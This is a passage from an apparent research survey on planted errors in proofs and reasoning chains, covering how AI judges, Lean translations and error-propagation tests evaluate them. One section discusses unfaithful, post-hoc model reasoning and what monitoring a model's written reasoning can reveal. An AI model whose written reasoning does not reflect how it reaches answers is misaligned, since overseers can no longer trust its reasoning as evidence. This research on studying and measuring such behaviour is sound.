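Grading prompts for AI judges can make a similar distinction. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) separates a "critical error", which breaks the logic of the proof, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be correct but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the judge skips the steps that rely on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses the same two categories and instructs the judge to describe a justification gap, assume that the step's conclusion is true, and check the rest. A judge that follows this instruction can report both a gap at step 3 and a false equation at step 7. If it may name only one step, its answer depends on whether the gap counts as an error.

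*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof checker whose strictness the user can change. A language model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and then checks each module separately. Another call to the model takes all the objections and a description of how strict to be, and determines which objections count.

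Writing out the premises can also expose a missing justification. One proof established that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second, so the lemma needed an argument that the proof didn't contain.

### Judges that fill gaps and judges that refuse to

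Even with a clear rule, an AI judge may supply a missing step without noticing that the writer left it out. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a set of 900 logic puzzles in everyday settings. To check a solution, a language model translates each step into formal logic. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, then tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites.

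Wu and colleagues describe a solution in which one step concluded "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the puzzle's rule that the two together imply "Controlled". Prover9 rejected the step because the two facts alone don't imply the conclusion. The language models that directly judged the solution accepted the step. Wu and colleagues call this a "gap-filling bias" and suggest that judges reconstruct missing rules from the context or their own assumptions.

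The judges' mistake was mild. The missing rule was in the puzzle, so the conclusion followed from the puzzle as a whole. The step was invalid only because it had to follow from the premises it cited. A human marker might have only asked for the citation. The case would be stronger evidence of a bias if the rule had been absent from the puzzle and the judges had still accepted the step.

Wu and colleagues also found the opposite mistake. In another solution to the same puzzle, a step combined three premises: either A or B holds, A rules out infection, and B rules out infection. The step concluded that there was no infection. Prover9 confirmed that the conclusion followed, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging without Prover9, labeled the step invalid.

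Across a larger sample, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human annotators on 77.25% of steps when it judged them directly, even with a reference solution. When it only translated the steps and Prover9 checked them, agreement was 98.80% without a reference solution. These figures combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected steps, so they don't show how often judges fill gaps.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tried to prevent gap-filling by making the judge write out what each step needs. The test used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level problems. Human experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid, and the errors were natural.

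Sun's system, which runs on GPT-5.4, splits a proof into steps and expands each one without changing its conclusion or method. For each step, it lists the facts from the proof, the results from outside it, and the routine facts a writer would normally leave out. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise source.

The system marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a false statement or an invalid inference, and it then re-examines that verdict. A step that it merely fails to complete stays open. But the system accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and it rejects the proof after five consecutive attempts without progress. So a gap that it can't fill leads to rejection even if it finds nothing false.

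Sun compared this system with three simpler ones, running each three times. A system counted as correct on an invalid proof only if it also identified a step that was wrong.

| System | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex coding tool, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
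| GPT-5.4 in Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's system | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's system caught every invalid proof, but it judged no more proofs correctly overall than the version that went sentence by sentence, because it rejected one more invalid proof but also one more valid one. With so few proofs, this is little evidence that the lists of facts helped. Both systems did better than those that judged the whole proof at once.

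Sun's system rejected three valid proofs, each of which relied on a convention that its writer had left unstated. One concerned a class of groups that specialists assume to be linear, which roughly means that their elements are matrices. The general definition doesn't require this, and the system did not assume it. The other two proofs were solutions to the same problem, and both divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but experts take it for granted that they are positive in matrices of this kind. Sun calls these rejections "pedantic hyper-rigor", but they could equally be correct under a stricter rule that requires proofs to state such conventions.

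The system verified the first of these proofs when Sun supplied both the linearity condition and a sketch of the reference solution, so the condition may not be why it succeeded. Sun reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", but suspects that the model had been trained on public discussion of the problems.

Unstated conventions cause the same difficulty for anyone who plants omissions. If a researcher deletes the condition that the diagonal entries are positive, a specialist may assume it and see no error, while a reader from another field may report one. To score either reader fairly, the researcher has to state which conventions apply.

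## Rewriting the later steps and checking the planted error

After corrupting step k, a researcher can leave the later steps unchanged or recompute them. In either case, the researcher has to confirm that step k is now wrong.

### Unchanged and recomputed steps

The sign slip in the solution of x² = 3x gives these two chains:

| Step | Correct chain | Later steps unchanged | Later steps recomputed |
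|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² − 3x = 0 | x² − 3x = 0 | x² − 3x = 0 |
| 2 | x(x − 3) = 0 | x(x + 3) = 0 | x(x + 3) = 0 |
| 3 | x = 0 or x = 3 | x = 0 or x = 3 | x = 0 or x = −3 |
| 4 | The sum is 3 | The sum is 3 | The sum is −3 |

A reader can detect the error in the unchanged chain without expanding the bracket, because steps 2 and 3 do not match, but in the recomputed chain the reader has to compare step 2 with step 1.

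Recomputing the steps after a planted error can make the error harder to locate but easier to detect. The recomputed chain gives −3 as a solution to x² = 3x, and substituting it gives 9 on the left and −9 on the right. The reader can then tell that the chain contains an error, but not where. If the later steps are left unchanged, the solutions pass this check. Results from the two kinds of chain are therefore not directly comparable.

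Some planted errors make the later steps impossible to recompute. Suppose the error miscopies 3x as −3, so that step 1 becomes x² + 3 = 0. This equation has no real solutions, so the chain has none to add up. The researcher has to discard the edit or write different steps, which may contain new errors. If a language model rewrites the steps, it may also return to the correct value without noting the change, so someone has to check the later steps as well as the planted one.

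### Labelling the carried-forward steps

Researchers label carried-forward steps by different rules, and a longer version of the chain shows how the rules differ:

1. x² − 3x = 0.
2. x(x + 3) = 0. (planted error)
3. So x = 0 or x = −3.
4. The equation in step 1 is quadratic, so it has at most two solutions.
5. To recap, the solutions found are 0 and −3.
6. Their sum is −3.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) labels the planted step and every step after it as wrong, including step 4, which is true and depends only on step 1.

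Mukherjee and colleagues use a graph to distinguish such steps. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one were removed. An arrow runs from each premise to the step that uses it. Here, arrows run from step 1 to steps 2 and 4, from step 2 to step 3, and from step 3 to steps 5 and 6.

A language model first lists the premises of each step. It then checks the step on its own for calculation mistakes, and together with its premises for invalid inferences. Finally, a program goes through the graph and labels a step an accumulation error if the model found nothing wrong with it but one of its premises is wrong. Step 2 doesn't match step 1, so it is a native error. Steps 3, 5 and 6 are accumulation errors, and step 4 is correct.

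*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which uses reasoning chains about sound recordings, has a more lenient rule. A later step is wrong if it adds an error or uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates earlier steps.

| Step | Everything after the error is wrong | Steps that rest on the error are wrong | Steps that use the error to advance are wrong |
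|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (planted) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The chain has five, four or three wrong steps, depending on the rule. Where they can, Zhao and colleagues also give a step that carries a mistake forward the same error type as the original mistake. If one step includes a false report of a dog bark and the answer in a later step is based on it, both steps count as errors about whether a sound exists. Step 6 above would likewise be an algebra error, even though its addition is right.

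### How well the premise graph works

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with a baseline in which the model saw the whole solution so far and labeled the next step. They used school problems whose incorrect solutions contained natural errors.

| Steps labelled correctly | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, graph | Llama 3.1 70B, baseline | Llama 3.1 70B, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 96% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
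| Native errors | 48% | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| Accumulation errors | 13% | 45% | 12% | 58% |

The large gain on accumulation errors comes partly from how the two methods assign that label. In the baseline, the model has to label a step as an accumulation error even though the step's reasoning is valid, and some of its instructions are to focus only on whether the current step is valid. With the graph, the program assigns the label once the model has found the native error. The smaller gain on native errors is better evidence that showing a model only the premises helps it check a step.

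The graph can be wrong. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the premises, but about 30% of those it listed were not needed. Extra premises can produce wrong labels, although Mukherjee and colleagues regard them as harmless because a reader can still verify the step. If the model added an arrow from step 2 to step 4 in the example, the program would label step 4 an accumulation error.

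The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and found problems with 4 of the premise annotations and 5 of the error annotations.

The collection also includes 190 chains in which GPT-4o planted an error and revised the later steps to match. Mukherjee and colleagues consider these more realistic than chains with unchanged later steps, but they didn't test the same chains with and without the revisions. Even with the revisions, the planted errors were easier than natural ones. In the baseline, GPT-4o labelled 75% of steps correctly in the school problems with planted errors and 54% in those with natural errors.

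### Planting errors with a symbolic prover

A language model that plants an error and rewrites the later steps can fail at either task. Chi and Wang instead do both with a symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts by fixed rules. This limits their method to problems in formal logic.

Suppose there are four lamps, A, B, C and D. Exactly one of A and B is on, exactly one of B and C is on, and exactly one of C and D is on. Lamp A is on.

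| Step | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is on, so B is off | A is on, so B is off |
| 2 | B is off, so C is on | B is off, so C is off |
| 3 | C is on, so D is off | C is off, so D is on |

The method has six stages:

1. A program starts from the conclusion it wants to reach, "D is off", and works backwards through a stock of rule templates. The prover checks that each step follows from the facts available.
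2. The program chooses a step k to corrupt, here step 2.
3. It applies an error that the rule at step k allows. An "exactly one" rule can be misread as "both or neither", which gives "C is off". It can't be used in the wrong direction, because that error needs an if–then rule.
4. The prover tests whether the new conclusion follows from the initial facts and the steps before k. If it does, the program discards the example. "C is off" passes, because it doesn't follow from "B is off" and "exactly one of B and C is on".
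5. The program treats "C is off" as a fact and recomputes the later steps, so D is now on.
6. A language model translates both chains into English.

The fifth stage needs care because the facts now contradict each other. The rules imply that C is on, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover that could use all the facts freely could derive both "D is on" and "D is off". Chi and Wang avoid this by applying the original chain's rules to the corrupted values.

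Formally, an example consists of a goal G, a correct chain C⁺, a corrupted chain C⁻, a position k and an error type e. Let Pₜ be the initial facts together with all steps before step t. A step is *prefix-valid* if its conclusion follows from Pₜ under the rules. The chains have to meet three conditions:

- For every t < k, step t is the same in C⁺ and C⁻.
- Step k of C⁻ is not prefix-valid given Pₖ, and its error has type e.
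- The steps of C⁻ after k come from recomputing the chain with the corrupted conclusion at step k.

The second condition doesn't suit every error. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, about a baker called Monkey Buns, step 4 of the correct chain concludes that he makes animal-shaped pastries, and step 5 uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain skips step 4 and goes directly to the conclusion of step 5. But the skipped step can be derived from the prefix, so that conclusion still follows from the prefix, and the test in the fourth stage would discard the example.

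Chi and Wang call such errors structural and check them differently. The program confirms that the step uses a rule in the wrong direction, uses a fact before the chain has established it, or breaks the required order in some other way. Structural errors make up about 21% of their 20,000 training examples, so the non-derivability test covers only the rest.

The rest of the Monkey Buns chain reaches the same conclusions as the correct chain, but Chi and Wang's labelling rule marks all of it as wrong. The rule is even harder to defend for another structural type, which repeats a derivation the chain has already made. The repetition adds nothing, but every step still follows from the steps before it. Chi and Wang mark the repeated step and all later steps as wrong in 1,185 training examples of this type.

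Translating the chains into English can introduce clues or other problems. The model invents a short story about a character and writes two sentences for each fact, one for when it is true and one for when it is false. Both chains use these same sentences. The model's instructions identify the wrong steps and forbid words that would reveal them, such as "mistake", "unsupported" and "assumes". Other differences in wording could remain, and a researcher could look for them by replacing every fact with the same placeholder and testing whether a classifier still recognizes the wrong steps.

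Some correct steps also conflict with the story. One character grows up in a foggy coastal town, but a step in the correct chain concludes that the character's childhood was "spent far from any coastline". A judge that saw the story could reasonably object to that step.

### Results on logic and mathematics

Chi and Wang tested five models on 100 of their chains, each with 7 to 10 steps. First-error accuracy is the share of chains in which the model correctly identified the first wrong step, and all-step accuracy is the share of individual steps it classified correctly.

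| Model | First-error accuracy | All-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.825 | 0.941 |
| GPT-5 | 0.575 | 0.866 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.333 | 0.608 |
| GPT-4o | 0.160 | 0.479 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.103 | 0.632 |

A gap between the columns would appear even if finding the first error took only ordinary step classification, although they take the gap as evidence that it takes more. A model that judges steps one by one can name the first error only if it classifies every step up to and including that one correctly. If Gemini 3.1 judged each step correctly with probability 0.941, independently of the others, it would locate an error at step 3 with probability 0.941³, or about 0.83. For GPT-5 and an error at step 4, the same calculation gives 0.866⁴, or about 0.56. Both are close to the observed scores, though how well this explains the gap depends on where the errors were.

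Chi and Wang also used the 20,000 examples to train process reward models from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In their tests, the original model wrote eight solutions to each logic problem, the reward model scored every step, and they selected the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was higher with the trained reward model than with the untrained model as scorer, rising from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen.

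These gains look smaller next to some alternatives. A version of Qwen adapted to mathematics reached 0.610 without the new data. For Llama, Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 when taking the most common of the eight answers, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which is higher than the score of their trained model.

Training on logic helped only a little with mathematics. Llama's ProcessBench score, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 4.1 out of 100 before this training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The model may have learned something general about unsupported steps, but the first score is so low that part of the gain could come from learning to answer in the required form. Training another copy on the same examples with shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations.

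### Checking edits with models and people

Ordinary mathematical writing has no fixed list of rules, so a symbolic prover can't directly test whether an edited step follows from the steps before it. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used models and people to check the edits instead. They took 1,179 error-free solutions from ProcessBench and divided them into 12,784 steps, each paired with the earlier steps it depends on. GPT-5.2 then made a small, plausible change to each step, meant to make the step false or invalid.

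Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, compared the original and edited steps and worked out the correct result themselves. On average, they judged that 97.8% of the edits had made the step incorrect, which leaves about 280 that had not. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three, even though it was checking its own edits.

Four people then checked 219 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an edit that the person thought was effective, so the true share of failed edits may be below 2.2%. Removing every edit the models had rejected changed none of the main scores by more than 0.01.

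This check works for false statements but not for every invalid inference. The models had instructions to reject an edit if faulty reasoning still led to a correct result. They would therefore reject a circular proof of a true theorem, even if the circularity was the planted error. A researcher who plants errors of that kind has to check instead whether the step follows from its prefix.

Cornish and colleagues made a second set of edits with fixed rules, which mostly changed a number or an operator. Some of these edits left the statement true, as when "17 is odd" became "13 is odd". This is one reason they used GPT-5.2's edits for their main results.

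### Why translating a step into Lean can mislead

Translating the edited step into Lean and checking whether it has a proof can miss the planted error, because the translation often repairs it. Cornish and colleagues found this with pairs they built to test translation programs. One edited step contained 2 × 54 = 118, but the translator StepFun changed it to 2 × 54 = 108, which Lean accepts.

Other repairs are harder to notice. One edited step wrongly factors 1/(n² + 5n + 4) as 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)). Qwen Plus translated n as a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both fractions become 0 and the false equation becomes provable. When Claude Opus 4.7 translated another false equation, it added the equation itself as an assumption, which makes the proof trivial. In each case, a researcher who relied on the translation would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed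 to introduce an error.

A translation can also make a correct step look false. One solution uses a³ + b³ + c³ = 3, which is true when a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1. The translator Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but dropped the one that a, b and c are the roots. A prover then refuted the statement with the values 1, −1 and −1. If someone had planted an error in that step, the refutation would have seemed to confirm the error even if the edit had left the step true.

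The four general-purpose models repaired fewer errors than the four specialized translators, but their prompt told them not to correct mistakes. Goedel, one of the specialized translators, appeared to repair more errors when the edits were rule-based than when GPT-5.2 made them. On the three harder sets of problems, the share of its translations that had a proof was 9 to 11 percentage points higher with the rule-based edits. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the rule-based errors were easier to notice and repair. More of the rule-based edits may instead have left the step true, leaving Goedel nothing to repair.

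### When Lean rejects a proof

If the original proof is in Lean, the researcher can edit it without translating it. Wang and colleagues made all the broken proofs in their dataset, APRIL, this way. Ulusan and colleagues made 50 of the 250 pairs in FormalRewardBench by making small changes to correct proofs. Both groups kept only the edited proofs that Lean rejected.

The other 200 pairs in FormalRewardBench were not made by editing a correct proof. Fifty use failed proofs by other models, with added comments that justify the faulty reasoning. For the remaining 150, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a new answer from the theorem, either a proof with a typical mistake, a long and elaborate proof that fails, or a Python program. So most of the pairs have no single edited step for a reader to locate.

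A Python program may compute the right result, but Ulusan and colleagues count it as wrong because the task asks for a Lean proof. They didn't run these answers through Lean. When comparing a Lean proof with a Python program, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the proof in both orders for 72% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so for 38%. CompassJudger-14B, a much smaller model trained to compare answers, did so for all of them. The larger models may have given the programs credit for a correct calculation. If so, their low scores don't show that they missed a mathematical error.

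Lean can also reject correct mathematics, as it did when the facts a < b and b < c came in the wrong order. Ulusan and colleagues give another example, the theorem n + 0 = n. The correct proof uses the library result `add_zero`, which is the same statement, while the broken proof uses `zero_add`, which is 0 + n = n. Lean rejects the broken proof because the form doesn't match, but a mathematician would probably accept either result because the order of addition doesn't matter.

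Many of the broken proofs in APRIL have the same problem. Wang and colleagues made 62,150 of them, or about 24%, by swapping one tactic for another. For example, the tactic `nlinarith` can prove some inequalities that contain products, while `linarith` handles only linear ones. If `linarith` replaces `nlinarith` and fails, the inequality is unchanged and still follows from the same facts, but the new tactic is too weak to prove it.

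Another 60% of the proofs in APRIL contain a substituted theorem. Some of these substitutions are mathematical errors, because the new theorem requires a condition that doesn't hold or proves something different. Others may fail only because the new theorem states the same fact in a form that Lean can't match to the goal. Lean rejects both kinds, so the rejection alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

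This matters less for training a model to repair Lean code, because the model has to fix either kind of failure. After training on APRIL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct repaired 27.4% of broken proofs in a single attempt, up from 1.1%. But it matters a great deal for testing whether a judge can find mathematical errors. A judge that accepts the inequality after the swap to `linarith` is right about the mathematics, but its verdict would count as wrong under the answer key.

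To confirm that an edited statement is false, a researcher can have a prover try to prove its negation. Cornish and colleagues do this with their translated steps, and treat a step as inconclusive if the prover can prove neither the statement nor its negation. This test doesn't work for edits that change only a tactic, because the statement stays the same. For those edits, a stronger prover can attempt the step using only the facts that the edited proof cites. If it succeeds, the edit probably broke only the Lean code, although a strong enough prover may also fill a real gap in the argument.

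## What a model does when it continues from a wrong step

To measure how much a planted error affects a model, researchers cut the chain off after the error, have the model write the rest, and compare the new final answer with the original one.

### The propagation rate and its control

The *propagation rate* is the share of these continuations that end in a wrong answer. On its own it can overstate the effect of the planted error, because a model sometimes goes wrong after a correct prefix too. The researcher therefore needs a control, in which the same model continues the same chain from the same point without the error.

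Aravindan and Kejriwal ran this control on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Ministral 3B, a small model, reached a wrong answer after 78% of the corrupted prefixes and 20% of the clean ones, so the error accounts for the difference of 58 percentage points. The model would otherwise have solved 80% of the problems, and the error made it fail on 58/80 of those, or about 73%. The 73% figure assumes that the planted error never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

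Jia and Mu omit the control. They use only chains that the model wrote itself and that led to the right answer, and they have the model always choose the most probable next word. A clean prefix should then lead to the same answer, so c should be close to zero.

The procedure comes from the "adding mistakes" test of Lanham and colleagues. They had a language model write the mistaken sentence, using at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and counted how often the final answer stayed the same. If it rarely changed, they took this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the written steps had little influence on the answer. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the results varied widely, and larger models tended to be less faithful to their written reasoning.

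An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored its written steps or may have noticed the error and corrected it. Larger models may be better at correcting errors, which would make them look less faithful on this test.

### Seven edits on three sets of questions

Jia and Mu separate these cases by distinguishing three outcomes: the model ignores the error, openly corrects it or follows it. They mainly studied Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. They gave it 11,390 questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 that it answered correctly in at least three steps.

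They then corrupted a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each chain, using seven kinds of edit. In the main experiment, they used the first two in the table, which are numerical, only on GSM8K. They used the other five, which are textual, on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Edit | What it does | Propagation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Changes a number | 8.6% |
| Operation swap | Changes an operator, such as + to − | 2.6% |
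| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer as certain | 36.8% |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the correct answer | 34.0% |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | 32.8% |
| False analogy | Inserts a misleading analogy | 29.6% |
| Premise contradiction | Negates a factual claim | 19.3% |

This produced 21,238 continuations that they could classify. The errors propagated far more often on the sets where Gemma was less accurate to begin with:

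| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Error ignored | Error openly corrected | Error followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written chain has little effect on the answer on easy tasks but determines it on hard ones. If so, someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning learns little when the task is easy, and has to catch the error before the model acts on it when the task is hard.

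The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people read 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the program had counted as wrong and found that 14 had reached the right answer. In most of these 14, the program had recorded a stray letter "A" as the model's answer. In a small random sample, the readers found wrong answers in 6 of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, while the program had counted 11 of the same 25 as wrong. They found wrong answers in 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K, so the order of the three sets stayed the same but the gaps were smaller.

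### Whether the task or the edit matters more

GSM8K's rate may be low because it is the easiest of the three sets or because it is the only one that received numerical edits. To separate these explanations, Jia and Mu rewrote the textual edits to assert wrong numbers and applied them to GSM8K. They also applied numerical edits to harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

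| Propagation rate | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edits | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Textual edits | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit propagated more on the harder task. In a statistical model fitted to all 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%.

The table doesn't support such a lopsided split. Changing the kind of edit on multistep arithmetic moved the rate by 46 points, while changing the task for textual edits moved it by only 12. The statistical model treats multistep arithmetic as the highest level of difficulty, and the data at that level contain only numerical edits. It therefore attributes the entire 64.5% to difficulty, although textual edits on the same problems had much less effect. Numerical edits propagated slightly less than textual ones in evaluating true-or-false expressions and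 counting objects. A wrong number seems to matter most when the rest of the solution has to calculate with it.

The size of the numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer in 68.1% of continuations on multistep arithmetic, and doubling the number and adding 3 did so in 64.5%. On GSM8K the rates for the same two changes were 6.1% and 8.6%.

Comparisons within MMLU are better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because every question has four options and received the same five edits. Errors propagated in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% on college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

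Even here, luck could explain part of the difference. Suppose the model either solves a question or picks one of the four options at random. To score 36%, it would have to solve about 15% of the questions and guess another 21% correctly, so more than half of its correct chains would be lucky guesses. At 93% accuracy, lucky guesses would make up under 3% of correct chains. A model that has guessed has no sound reasoning to return to, so almost any disturbance could change its answer. Continuing from the clean prefix wouldn't reveal this, because a model that always picks the most probable next word would repeat its guess. A better control would replace the step with a correct paraphrase and count how often that changes the answer.

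The same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a less accurate model, gave higher rates in the same order: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, but errors propagated in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of its continuations. Jia and Mu suggest that its training made it better at checking its own work. But they edited the solution it wrote after its thinking, so if the thinking stayed in view, the model may have copied the right values from there.

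### Ignoring an error and correcting it

Jia and Mu had a language model, Claude Haiku, help decide whether Gemma had ignored or corrected an error. They reclassified the 15,336 continuations with right answers using four different prompts, and the share counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate was the same under all four prompts because it depends only on the final answer.

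One of their examples shows why the prompts disagree. The task is to evaluate "not(True) and False", and the planted step states that not(True) is True. The continuation reads "not(True) and False = False and False = False". Gemma has used the right value without mentioning the wrong one. The prompt behind the table above counts this as a correction, because the right value replaced the wrong one. A stricter prompt counts it as ignoring the error, because nothing in the text refers to it. (The wrong value would have given the same answer here, since "True and False" is also False.)

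The two human readers did not have this problem. They used written criteria that required some sign in the text that the model had detected the error, and they agreed on 97.4% of 500 continuations. The original labels counted 119 of these as corrected, but the readers classified 86 of those as ignored. The table's figures for open correction are therefore too high, particularly for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

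People can thus apply the distinction consistently once they have a definition. But when a model writes the right value without comment, they can't tell from the text whether it rejected the wrong value or never used it, and both cases count as ignoring the error.

### Continuing someone else's solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal found much larger effects on GSM8K. They tested 13 models on 100 problems, and the error was always a wrong result for one equation. Accuracy fell by 18 points on average, but the drop ranged from 58 points to none:

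| Model | Accuracy from clean prefix | Accuracy from corrupted prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

With 100 problems per model, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between the small and large models is too big for that. More capable models now exist, and they probably follow such errors even less often.

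In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more, and gives half of the total to a friend. The corrupted prefix contains the equation 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Mistral Large responded to a different planted error by proposing to "carefully review the partial solution and correct any mistakes". It then recalculated everything and got the right answer without naming the wrong equation, which falls between ignoring an error and openly correcting it.

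Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, with a propagation rate of 12.4% in one and an accuracy drop of 35 points in the other, although the problems come from the same collection. At least three differences in method could contribute:

- **The author of the chain.** In Jia and Mu's experiment the model continued its own solution. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it the start of the solution supplied with the problem, which it may have trusted more or found harder to pick up.
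- **The selection of problems.** Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had already solved without help. The other test also includes problems that it may be able to finish only with a correct start.
- **The edit.** Of the numerical edits that Jia and Mu made to Gemma's chains, 78% were operation swaps. If a swap turns 5 + 3 = 8 into 5 − 3 = 8, the right result is still there for the model to use. Aravindan and Kejriwal always changed the result itself.

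Aravindan and Kejriwal tried four other disturbances, and all did less damage. Changing the units partway through lowered scores by 9 points on average, though many of the questions didn't specify the unit of the answer. Adding a false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by 3 points, skipping steps by 2, and adding irrelevant remarks by less than 1.

### Early and late errors

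An early error can affect more steps than a late one, but it also leaves the model more chances to recover. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that late errors do more harm. They inserted errors at different steps of GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B continue. Some errors changed a number slightly, and others replaced an operator with its opposite.

| Steps in the solution | Step with the error | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
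|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |

They attribute this to "semantic commitment". They argue that the model can still reinterpret a wrong step early in a solution, but as it continues, it becomes tied to what it has written and stops correcting errors.

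The rows for operator errors suggest a simpler explanation. An error at step 2 lowered the score by 44 points when the solution had two steps and by 18 when it had three. A model can hardly have committed to a line of reasoning after one step, but in a two-step solution, the result of step 2 is the answer. In one example, the last step adds 90 and 30 to get 115, and all that remains is to write "The total is 115". To recover, the model would have to contradict the previous line.

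This doesn't explain why an error at step 3 of 4 did twice as much damage as one at step 2. The numbers are also uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If the appendix figures are correct, the position of a numerical error hardly mattered.

Jia and Mu found the opposite trend. Errors propagated in 33.5% of continuations when they came a quarter of the way through the solution, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. Three quarters of the way through a four-step solution is about step 3, so Jia and Mu wouldn't normally have edited the last step, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest drop. They also combined questions from all three sets, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only school arithmetic.

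Part of Jia and Mu's trend comes from the number of steps left to write. Errors propagated in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and in 41.0% with nine or more. Among chains with three or four steps left, the rate was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones, with no steady trend. So neither study shows that an error is more or less harmful just because it comes late. A cleaner test would use problems of equal difficulty and length, and would report the last step separately.

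### When the last line states the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether late errors matter because of the reasoning they disrupt or because the answer is usually written at the end. Unlike in the procedures above, the model reads a finished solution and gives the answer without writing any further steps. Garcia used a program to corrupt the first, middle or last third of each solution by changing numbers and swapping operators.

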